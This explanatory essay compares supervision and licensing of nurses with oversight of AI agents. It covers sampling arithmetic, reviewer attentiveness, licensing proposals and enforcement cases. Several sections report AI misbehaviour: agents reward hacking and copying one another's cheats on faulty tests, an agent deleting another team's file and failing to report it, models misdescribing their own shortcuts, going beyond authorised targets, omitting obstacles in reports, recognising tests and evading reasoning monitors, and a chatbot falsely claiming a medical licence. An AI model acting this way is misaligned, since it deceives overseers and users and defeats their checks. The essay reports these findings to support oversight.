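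Most of this evidence comes from nurses and associations who want the rules changed, and the physicians' association did not answer KBIA's questions. Nearly two-thirds of Missouri's advanced practice nurses work for large hospital systems, where most don't encounter these problems. Still, the accounts show how a supervision rule can fail even when everyone obeys it. A physician can sign the agreement, live within 75 miles and open 10% of the charts without learning much about the patients. The statute, as quoted by Counsel Stack, requires the nurse to submit the charts for review. A nurse who also chose which charts to submit could leave out the worrying ones.

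A company might name a manager as the "human in the loop" for an AI agent and record the manager's click beside each action. If the manager has three seconds for each action and can't see the documents behind it, the record shows only that somebody clicked. The company can learn more by inserting a few deliberate errors that are harmless if approved, and counting how many the manager catches.

### What a clean review can prove

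Suppose reviewers check 250 of an agent's cases and find no serious error. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero, because the reviewers may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

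The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 250 clean cases, the serious error rate is below about 1.2%, and with 1,000 it is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the next 10,000 cases could still include up to about 30 serious errors.

Sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 payments are harmful and the bookkeeper checks a random 5%, or 500 payments. Each harmful payment has a 95% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At Missouri's 10% rate for chart review, the bookkeeper would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and at its 20% rate for controlled drugs, about 11% of the time.

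The bookkeeper would have to check about 26% of the payments for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. At two minutes each, that would take about 87 hours instead of 17. A small sample works much better for common faults. If 1% of payments were wrong, the bookkeeper's sample of 500 would include about five wrong payments.

The bookkeeper can do better by checking the riskiest payments more often, as Missouri does with controlled drugs. Suppose eight of the ten harmful payments are among 1,000 that went to new bank accounts. Checking all 1,000 would cover those eight, whereas a random sample of the same size would include one harmful payment on average. The bookkeeper should still check some of the other payments at random, in case the company is wrong about which ones are risky.

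### Reviewers who approve by habit

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer recognises every serious error. In Anthropic's data, people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the requests they receive to run a command or take some other action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

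The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Asking people to approve everything the classifier let through would therefore have added little.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not risking their own code, with which developers may be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This difference is in the same direction as the test result, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do different work.

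If a reviewer notices only 13.6% of serious errors, 250 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 9%, not 1.2%. That reviewer would catch between one and two of the ten harmful payments on average after checking all 10,000, while a careful reviewer who checked a random 26% would catch between two and three. The 13.6% figure comes from approving computer commands and could be quite different for payments or prescriptions, but a company can measure its own reviewers' detection rate by planting errors.

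People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections are probably about taste or design, but they suggest that users read the plans. A bookkeeper might likewise do better to approve one list of the week's unusual payments than to answer 200 separate requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

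The work of checking AI output is likely to keep growing. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Those at software services companies consistently said that people had to check the AI's work, and that the amount to check was growing faster than they could review it.

### Errors that every copy shares

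Methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, is normally taken once a week, and taking it daily can kill. If a pharmacist misreads a weekly dose as a daily one, the mistake endangers that pharmacist's patients, but the pharmacist at the next branch will probably read the prescription correctly. If a chain uses the same AI agent in 400 branches and the agent misreads a certain way of writing the dose, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

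Shared errors undermine the assumption that cases are independent. If the first 250 prescriptions include none for methotrexate, reviewers who find no errors still learn nothing about how the agent handles that drug. If the 250 cases are 50 situations that each occur five times, and the agent always treats the same situation alike, the reviewers have only 50 independent observations, and the upper limit on the error rate is then about 6%. Reviewers can reduce these problems by choosing varied cases and deliberately including rare, dangerous ones.

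But a shared error is also easier to correct. Once one branch discovers the methotrexate mistake, the chain can stop every copy of the agent from handling the drug that afternoon, then search its records for every patient who received a daily dose. If a pharmacist had made the mistake, the chain could retrain that person, but it would not know which other pharmacists might do the same. Correcting the agent this way requires good records and someone with the authority to stop every copy.

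A second AI system that checks the first may share its errors. An architect at a telecommunications company, whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed, compares this to letting programmers write the tests for their own code. He wants separate AI systems to produce the work and the safeguards. A different model might well catch a misread dose that a copy of the first would miss, but models trained on similar text could still make some of the same mistakes.

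### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code was bound to fail. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report tasks they could not complete. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

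Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of the code their teammates had submitted, which software marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents without it. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, while 4% of those that saw only honest work did.

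Rejecting an AI agent's cheating may not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. The reviewer and the workers used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so one copy of a model can strictly review conduct that other copies engage in. However, the instructions in this experiment clearly described the forbidden conduct. A copy would be less likely to catch an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge.

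Correcting agents after a cheat had been accepted worked less well than warning them beforehand. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if nothing in the shared file marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the file did mark it that way. A supervisor who samples the work once a week may therefore find a cheat only after other agents have copied it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would help.

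Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. A reviewer who checked only one part of the network could easily have missed the cheating.

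The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Every experiment involved programming problems with one faulty test, so agents that pay suppliers or book appointments may behave differently.

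The cheating carried over less when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A deployer could therefore start a new agent for each task, which is easy to do, but the new agent would lose anything useful the old one had learned.

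## Licensing: testing who is fit to hold authority

A hospital can supervise a newly hired nurse less closely than it would a stranger, because a licensing board has already checked that the nurse can do the work. Several health-policy scholars and policy groups want a similar check for AI systems. Their proposals depend on the fourth premise, that examiners can test whether a delegate is fit for the work.

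### Licences, certificates and registers

Certification lets people who meet a standard advertise that they do, but unlike a licence, it leaves the work open to everyone. In most American states, anyone may repair cars for a living, but only mechanics who have passed the industry's tests may display its certificate. Registration usually requires little more than a name on an official list, so that the state can find the person if a customer complains. Job titles don't always follow these definitions. A registered nurse, for example, holds a licence.

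A hospital could use an AI system without a certificate if it thought the system was good enough, but it could not lawfully use an unlicensed system where the law required a licence. The Cicero Institute's model act includes both arrangements but calls them both licences. A company whose AI treats patients on its own must have a licence. A company whose AI only supplies information may apply for a voluntary licence, which is really a certificate, so that insurers can pay for the service separately.

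### What each step reveals about a person

American nurses and physicians generally go through five steps to get and keep a licence:

1. Education. Teachers at an accredited school see a student over several years, including on bad days. They can fail someone for faults that a written test would miss, such as handling patients roughly.
2. Examination. All candidates face comparable questions, so a lenient school can't simply pass its weak students on to the public. The result shows what the candidate knew on that day.
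3. Supervised practice. Working with real patients shows whether trainees can use their knowledge when information is missing and people interrupt them. It also shows whether they ask for help.
4. A check of character. The board looks for criminal convictions and past discipline, as a guide to how the person will behave when nobody is watching. This is a crude test, since many dishonest people have clean records.
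5. Renewal. Every few years, the practitioner typically reports further training and any new convictions. Boards rarely repeat the original examination, so renewal reveals more about a person's record than about their current skill.

The sequence works partly because human abilities tend to go together. An examination can't cover everything a nurse does, but someone who can explain how insulin works can almost certainly count four tablets and read the name on a wristband, so the examination doesn't need to test those skills separately.

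### Two proposals for a federal licence

Bressman and colleagues follow the human licensing sequence closely, although the table of parallels that Penn LDI reproduces has no row for character. In the table, AI "national board examinations" replace both the degree and the examination, and test each function for which the developer wants approval. The system then enters a "residency", a supervised pilot in health systems that a national body has accredited for the purpose. Keeping the licence current would require updated tests of each function every year and reports of the system's clinical results to a board.

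They would ideally give this work to a new federal board. The FDA could keep assessing systems before they reach the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle later oversight and discipline. Under a restricted licence, or for riskier functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. Liability would move to the developer as a system gained autonomy, which would give developers a reason not to ask for more autonomy than their products could justify.

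Rittenberg and colleagues called the idea of applying clinical licensure to AI a "clever thought experiment". The summary of their editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, lists two difficulties: defining who is responsible, and finding regulators with enough expertise. Responsibility is hard to define when several companies work on the same system. According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the developer would receive a licence for the base model. But another company may retrain that model for cardiology, and a third may connect it to drug databases, so the hospital would be using a system that the examiners never saw.

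Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published another proposal in April 2026. It is the framework for autonomous clinical AI that Hodges described. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explains how it would apply to a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians:

1. The AI system takes all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and any relevant specialty examinations. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on each.
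2. It works in the clinic under supervision until it has handled a set number of patients adequately, with clinicians reviewing the cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

The median is a higher standard than a physician has to meet, because many people pass with lower scores. But a current language model would probably meet it easily, since answering written questions about textbook knowledge is one of the things such models do best. Most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period.

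Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by fees from developers. The office would set the standards with help from specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programmes. Its certification would bind the states, which would still make rules on scope of practice and supervision. Bressman also favours a central body, and warns states that try licensing in the meantime not to let developers set the terms.

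Bergman accepts autonomous systems because there are too few physicians. AI that helps existing clinicians work faster can't replace tens of thousands of missing ones, but a system that handles routine visits by itself could add capacity. This argument is strongest in places like the rural clinic, where the alternative may be a wait of several weeks, and weaker where patients can already see a physician promptly.

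### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's act defines its AI "provider" as a company or other legal entity that operates the AI service. The company applies for the licence, buys malpractice insurance and posts a bond of at least $50,000. The licence holder therefore has money and a business to lose, which would not be true if the software itself were licensed.

Each licence has a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers software that the FDA has cleared, and Class C covers coaching, therapy and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The levels are as follows:

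| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, for a company that wants one anyway |
| L1 | Gives advice on critical or urgent conditions that people rely on in place of their own judgement |
| L2 | Acts under the supervision of a human who can intervene |
| L3 | Acts alone |

For example, a service that adjusted patients' blood-pressure drugs under a physician's supervision, without FDA clearance, would need a Class A licence at L2. To move to L3, the company would have to submit data showing that the service was at least as safe as human practitioners.

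Every new company starts with a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time, the state can limit the number of patients, the area and the conditions treated, and can require physicians to review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company must show that the service meets or exceeds human benchmarks. The standard is that of a reasonably prudent practitioner in the same specialty, which is probably a better test for a clinical service than an examination score.

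The act also includes a scope test much like Idaho's for pharmacists. An action is within scope if the law and the licence allow it, it fits the system's validated specifications and intended use, and a prudent human would do the same. This test is stricter for a general-purpose model than Idaho's would be, because it ties competence to what the company has validated and submitted to the state.

Two provisions weaken the trial period. First, the limits on area, patient numbers and sites do not apply to patients who consent and whom a physician certifies as having a high need, including people with several chronic illnesses. Some of the sickest patients could therefore use the service before the state had enough evidence to lift those limits. Second, if the state misses its decision deadline, usually 90 days, a company that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional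 licence for up to 90 days. An understaffed agency could therefore license a service without examining it. The institute wants to prevent officials from blocking applications by ignoring them, but it could instead have let companies ask a court to order a decision.

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* has nearly the same text, so the two documents are better counted as one proposal than as two independent endorsements. The ALEC version is a draft submitted by a member, and it becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on its board approve it.

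The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, the bill in Congress that prompted Bressman and colleagues to write, would require an AI system to have authorisation from both the state and the FDA before it could prescribe. The bill sets out no examination or supervised period of its own, but a state could choose to add them.

### Model, product or deployment

The proposals would give different people power over an AI system and hold different people responsible for it.

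| Proposal | Who licenses | What the licence covers | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Ideally a new federal board, working with the FDA and state boards | The base model, for approved functions | The clinician and institution, then the developer as autonomy grows |
| Bergman and colleagues | A new federal office | A system with a defined scope in a particular setting | The institution that deploys it has "real responsibility" |
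| Cicero Institute | A state licensing agency | A company's service, at a given class and autonomy level | The company, with a cap on some damages during the trial period |
| Healthy Technology Act | The state and the FDA | A product that prescribes | Left to other law |

Licensing the base model requires the least testing, because examiners test it once and every hospital can use the result. But the same model can behave differently when its instructions, tools or patients change. Bergman told Penn LDI that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a lesson that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

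Testing each deployment would catch more of these problems, but a chain of 400 clinics might need 400 supervised trials. It would be reasonable to examine the model once and then run a shorter trial at each site, concentrating on what differs there. For example, one clinic's records might list the dose per day and another's the dose per tablet. Hospitals already do something similar when they grant privileges to licensed surgeons.

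### Certificates for agents outside medicine

No practice act reserves paying bills or writing code for licence holders, so regulators would have little to enforce if they licensed agents to do this work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates instead. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the agent's work, while an observer only watches. A third party would assess the agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may run in a given environment.

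A company's payment agent might be certified at the approver level, meaning that it would pay a supplier only after someone had approved the payment. The company's bank could then refuse any payment without an approval. A very capable model could still receive a low level, because the certificate concerns how much the agent does alone, not how capable it is. But companies could lawfully run agents without a certificate, so the scheme would work only if banks and other services required one.

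Legal services are closer to medicine. The National Center for State Courts has suggested that states permit vetted AI tools, which would amount to licensing if unvetted tools remained illegal. There are so few rigorous studies of these tools that the vetting would have to start with almost no evidence.

### Right once and right every time

An exam score predicts conduct only if the candidate will perform consistently and can also do easier tasks that the exam didn't cover. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested both assumptions with 544 questions that most people find simple. In one, the candidate must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's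 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent, at 92.4%. Each of the top five got at least one right answer in every family, so they had the ability but did not use it every time.

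The questions overstate how often models fail at easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so the results may say little about an agent that reads only text. The failures are still a reason to be wary of the shortcut that human examinations rely on, because a model that passes all three steps of the medical examination could misread a column of figures in a way that no physician would.

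Small failure rates also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without a mistake about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and twenty steps about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A hospital that saw only a per-step exam score of 97% would overestimate how reliably the agent could do a twenty-step job.

Unlike a person, an AI model can be asked the same question a hundred times, with different names and numbers, without getting tired or remembering the last attempt. A licensing examination for AI should therefore report how often the system gets every version of a question right, as well as its average score. Examiners would also need to keep the questions secret, since a model might otherwise have trained on the answers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the questions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public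 record of safety tests, private for that reason.

### A character check for software

The Cicero Institute's act requires criminal background checks on the official responsible for compliance, the medical director, anyone who owns at least 10% of the company, and people who may treat patients or start clinical actions unsupervised. These checks might stop a convicted fraudster from opening an AI clinic, but they can't show whether the AI system itself takes dishonest shortcuts.

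A better counterpart is a Gray Swan test, published in December 2026, of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

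Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A licensing board that tested only knowledge could miss these differences.

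Gray Swan's test is in some ways better than a nursing board's. The board can only look for offences that somebody has already recorded, whereas Gray Swan can put a model in a tempting situation many times and watch what it does. The test is also fairly easy to repeat with the next model.

But an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. A hospital could perhaps keep the first model away from the one kind of work where it cheats. Results from one test also may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's programming experiments, but it did in some of Gray Swan's scenarios.

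Character checks also assume that small offences predict larger ones. Bar examiners worry about an applicant who has falsified expense claims because the applicant may one day hold clients' money. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the same argument about AI. There is some evidence for it. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But that result concerns the effects of training, and it doesn't establish how well a cheating rate of 4% or 8% predicts a model's conduct when prescribing.

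Boards commonly ask human applicants to disclose past misconduct, and may treat a false answer as worse than the offence. Such questions work poorly with AI models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cyber security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five models took banned shortcuts. When researchers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating and warns that this model may have missed some. An examiner should therefore rely on records of what a system did and give little weight to its own account.

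### New versions and recognised tests

A pharmacist is still the same person days after passing a licensing examination, but a developer can replace an AI model in that time and give the new model nearly the same name. The earlier model's test results may not apply to its replacement.

Some replacement models behave much better than their predecessors. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A board that had refused GPT-5.6 Sol a licence on these grounds would have had good reason to reconsider when GPT-6 Astra replaced it.

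*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the more mixed safety results that OpenAI published for the next update in November 2026. The two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a clinic, a system that failed to mention a missing laboratory result could mislead a physician even if everything it did mention was correct. Transferring GPT-6 Astra's licence to its successors without retesting them would have missed this change.

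OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes a good result harder to interpret, because a model that was careful only during tests would get the same score. It does not prove that the model behaves worse at other times, just as a driver who knows the examiner is in the car may still drive the same way afterwards. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that things have got worse. That may be too pessimistic about any single test, but a licensing board could not easily show that he was wrong.

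Reading the model's written reasoning might help to distinguish the two cases. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests. The supervised pilots that Bressman and Bergman propose are more promising, since they use real patients. A system could still behave differently once the supervision ended, so reviewers should keep checking some cases at random without marking which ones.

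### Retesting, fixed versions and monitoring

The scholars and policy groups who want to license clinical AI all expect to recheck it. Bressman and colleagues would rerun the tests every year, Bergman and colleagues would renew the licence every one or two years, and the Cicero Institute would require annual performance reports. New models come out more often than that. Gray Swan lists five from Google DeepMind and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026. Models from the same family can also behave differently. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon.

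A regulator could instead tie the licence to one exact version, so that it lapses when the developer changes the model. Suppose a board wants to be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious error. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would take 150 working days, or about seven months, to reach that number. If the developer releases a new version every three months, no version would finish its supervised period. Ten clinics could pool their cases and finish in 15 days, but each would learn less about how the system worked with its own patients.

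Strict licences by version would also delay repairs. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, a board could order a developer to patch a faulty model. The patched model is a new version, and the patch may have changed something else. The board could rerun all the automatic tests after every change, which might take hours, and require a new supervised period only for larger changes. Developers have an interest in calling changes small, so the board should probably decide which ones are large from the test results.

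The deployer also needs to know which version it is using. The Cicero Institute's proposed act would make companies keep an unalterable copy of every version for two years, including the model's internal settings and its instructions, so that investigators could replay a past decision. But the act exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. Many clinical services are likely to run on those models, so an investigator might recover the company's instructions but not the model that used them. The state could close much of this gap by licensing a service only if the model's developer agreed to keep the licensed version available.

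Monitoring an AI system in use measures its conduct directly instead of predicting it from an examination, and covers situations the examiners never thought of. The Cicero Institute would require companies to report material near misses and malfunctions as well as injuries, and the state could suspend a licence if the results got worse. Bergman wants each health system to measure outcomes in its own patients. But monitoring reveals a fault only after the AI system has made a mistake with a real patient, so it can't justify giving a new one broad authority on its first day.

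A small organisation can use the same methods without a licensing board. The kitchenware shop with the refund agent could keep 300 past complaints, with the right decision for each, and run the agent through them all several times whenever the model, its instructions or the refund tool changes. It could include a few complaints where the agent would have to bend a rule to satisfy the customer. If the developer allows it, the shop should keep using the old version until the new one passes. It should also add a case whenever a clerk corrects the agent, because past complaints won't cover faults in new products.

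## Enforcement: discipline, unauthorised practice and liability

The board that licenses a nurse can also revoke the licence. It cannot do this to people who were never licensed, so practice acts prohibit them from doing the reserved work or using the protected title. Regulators have begun to enforce both prohibitions against AI systems and the companies that offer them.

### How a board disciplines a nurse

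In the Texas clinic described earlier, a physician asked a registered nurse to sedate a patient with propofol. If the nurse had agreed, outside the few situations that the Texas Board of Nursing allows, the case would probably go through these steps:

1. Complaint. The patient, a colleague or the clinic reports the nurse to the board.
2. Investigation. The board's staff collect the sedation records, interview witnesses and ask the nurse for an explanation. They close many cases at this point because the evidence is weak or the nurse broke no rule.
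3. Settlement or hearing. Many nurses agree to a penalty. If a nurse contests the charge, a judge or hearing officer takes evidence from both sides.
4. Sanction. A minor breach might lead to a warning or a fine. Probation lets the nurse keep working under conditions, such as taking a course in sedation. Suspension stops the nurse from working for a time, and revocation ends the licence.
5. Entry in a register. The board reports the sanction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of discipline and malpractice payments.

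Hospitals must search the data bank before they grant a physician privileges, and every two years afterwards. A physician who has lost a licence in one state therefore can't easily start again in another. If patients are in immediate danger, a board can suspend a licence before the hearing.

American boards discipline fewer than 1% of physicians and nurses in a typical year. This could mean nearly everyone practises well or boards overlook a lot of bad practice. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, takes the second view in her book *The Licensing Racket*, which criticises boards for letting dangerous practitioners keep working. Boards also tend to act late because they usually wait for complaints, which people usually make after something has gone wrong.

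Boards can be much stricter with outsiders. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth describes a programmer in Tennessee who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals to keep out known sex offenders. The state's board for alarm installers decided this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up in the meantime. The same board pursued someone for fitting a neighbour's doorbell camera. Most members of such boards belong to the profession and may see an unlicensed newcomer as a competitor.

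### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence. A court can order the offender to stop, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The state can therefore act earlier than a patient who sues for damages.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania used this law against Character.AI, a website where people talk to chatbot characters, most of them made by other users. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an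 assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The state argues that the company, not its chatbot character Emilie, practised medicine unlawfully by letting the character hold itself out to the public as a licensed doctor. This avoids the question of whether software can break a law written for people, but it requires the court to treat the chatbot's words as the company's conduct.

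According to the law firm Dechert, the company replies that its characters are fictional, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that a user who knows this can't reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said. A commentator quoted by TechTarget also expected the company to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A user created Emilie, but the company's AI model presumably composed the licence number during the conversation, so it is harder to treat the number as something a user posted.

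A disclaimer is a better defence for a chatbot that plays a pirate than for one that offers a depressed person an assessment. New York's Senate has passed a bill, S7263A, that would stop operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The state's attorney general would enforce penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Dechert. In June 2026, the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly.

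The suit did not quickly change what other companies' chatbots did. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's test on other services about a month later. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test. Other companies had had little time to react, and the case was still undecided, but the difference between the services suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour if they want to.

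Governor Josh Shapiro's administration has set up a 12-member task force and a way for the public to report chatbots that may be practising without a licence. But Character.AI alone has more than 18 million characters, so investigators can test only a tiny share by hand. The state would do better to make the company change how its model answers questions about licences than to make it remove characters one at a time.

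### Titles and claims

Title protection restricts what people may call themselves, whatever work they do. Florida, for example, allows only people with a nursing licence to call themselves registered nurses. *Protecting the Title 'Nurse'*, a Nurse.org article, counts similar language in at least 35 states. Oregon's 2025 title-protection law explicitly covers AI agents too.

A title ban is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to read the advertisement. It is also easy to get around, since a company could rename its "AI nurse" a "care assistant" without changing the software. Patients would be less likely to mistake it for a licensed person, but its advice would be no safer.

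Some states have therefore also restricted the work itself. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A company there couldn't avoid the ban by renaming a product that still provided therapy. But such a ban is harder to apply, because someone has to decide when a comforting conversation becomes therapy.

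In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, charged DoNotPay with deception. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its legal features. Because the charge was deception, the case did not depend on the use of a professional title, and the agency did not need to establish that the software had practised law.

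DoNotPay settled with the FTC. The final order required the company to pay $193,000, stop making deceptive claims about what its chatbot could do, and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, to replace any professional service.

The settlement rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about its product than a customer does. But it leaves a gap similar to the one in title protection, because a service that promises little might comply even if its legal advice is terrible.

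### Promising not to prosecute

Regulators rarely enforce the ban on unauthorised legal practice, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from two American legal reform centres. Many cases begin when a lawyer reports a competitor rather than when a customer complains of harm. Even so, developers limit what their tools do because they can't predict whether regulators will act against them.

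This caution can make a tool less useful. When the Los Angeles Superior Court redesigned its traffic tool to look up a driver's own citation and offer options for it, use more than tripled. Help tailored to someone's facts is also the kind most likely to count as legal advice, so a private developer might have left that feature out.

The toolkit recommends that a regulator announce in advance which services it will ordinarily leave alone, and on what conditions. This is a non-prosecution policy. Colorado adopted the first general one for unauthorised legal practice in September 2025. Bednarz and colleagues think every such policy should at least require the service to:

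- tell users clearly that an attorney is not giving them the advice;
- explain what it does with private information;
- get users' informed consent;
- stay within suitable limits, particularly where mistakes would do the most damage.

A housing charity in a state with such a policy might offer a chatbot to tenants facing eviction. If the chatbot meets the policy's conditions, the charity doesn't have to apply for anything, and the regulator will ordinarily leave it alone. But the policy doesn't change the law. A tenant who loses a home because the chatbot gave a wrong deadline can still sue, and the charity can't use the policy as a defence. The next head of the regulator could also withdraw the policy. In most states unauthorised practice is a crime as well as a civil offence, so the policy offers real protection only if prosecutors agree to it too. Colorado is an exception, because it enforces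 its ban only through civil proceedings.

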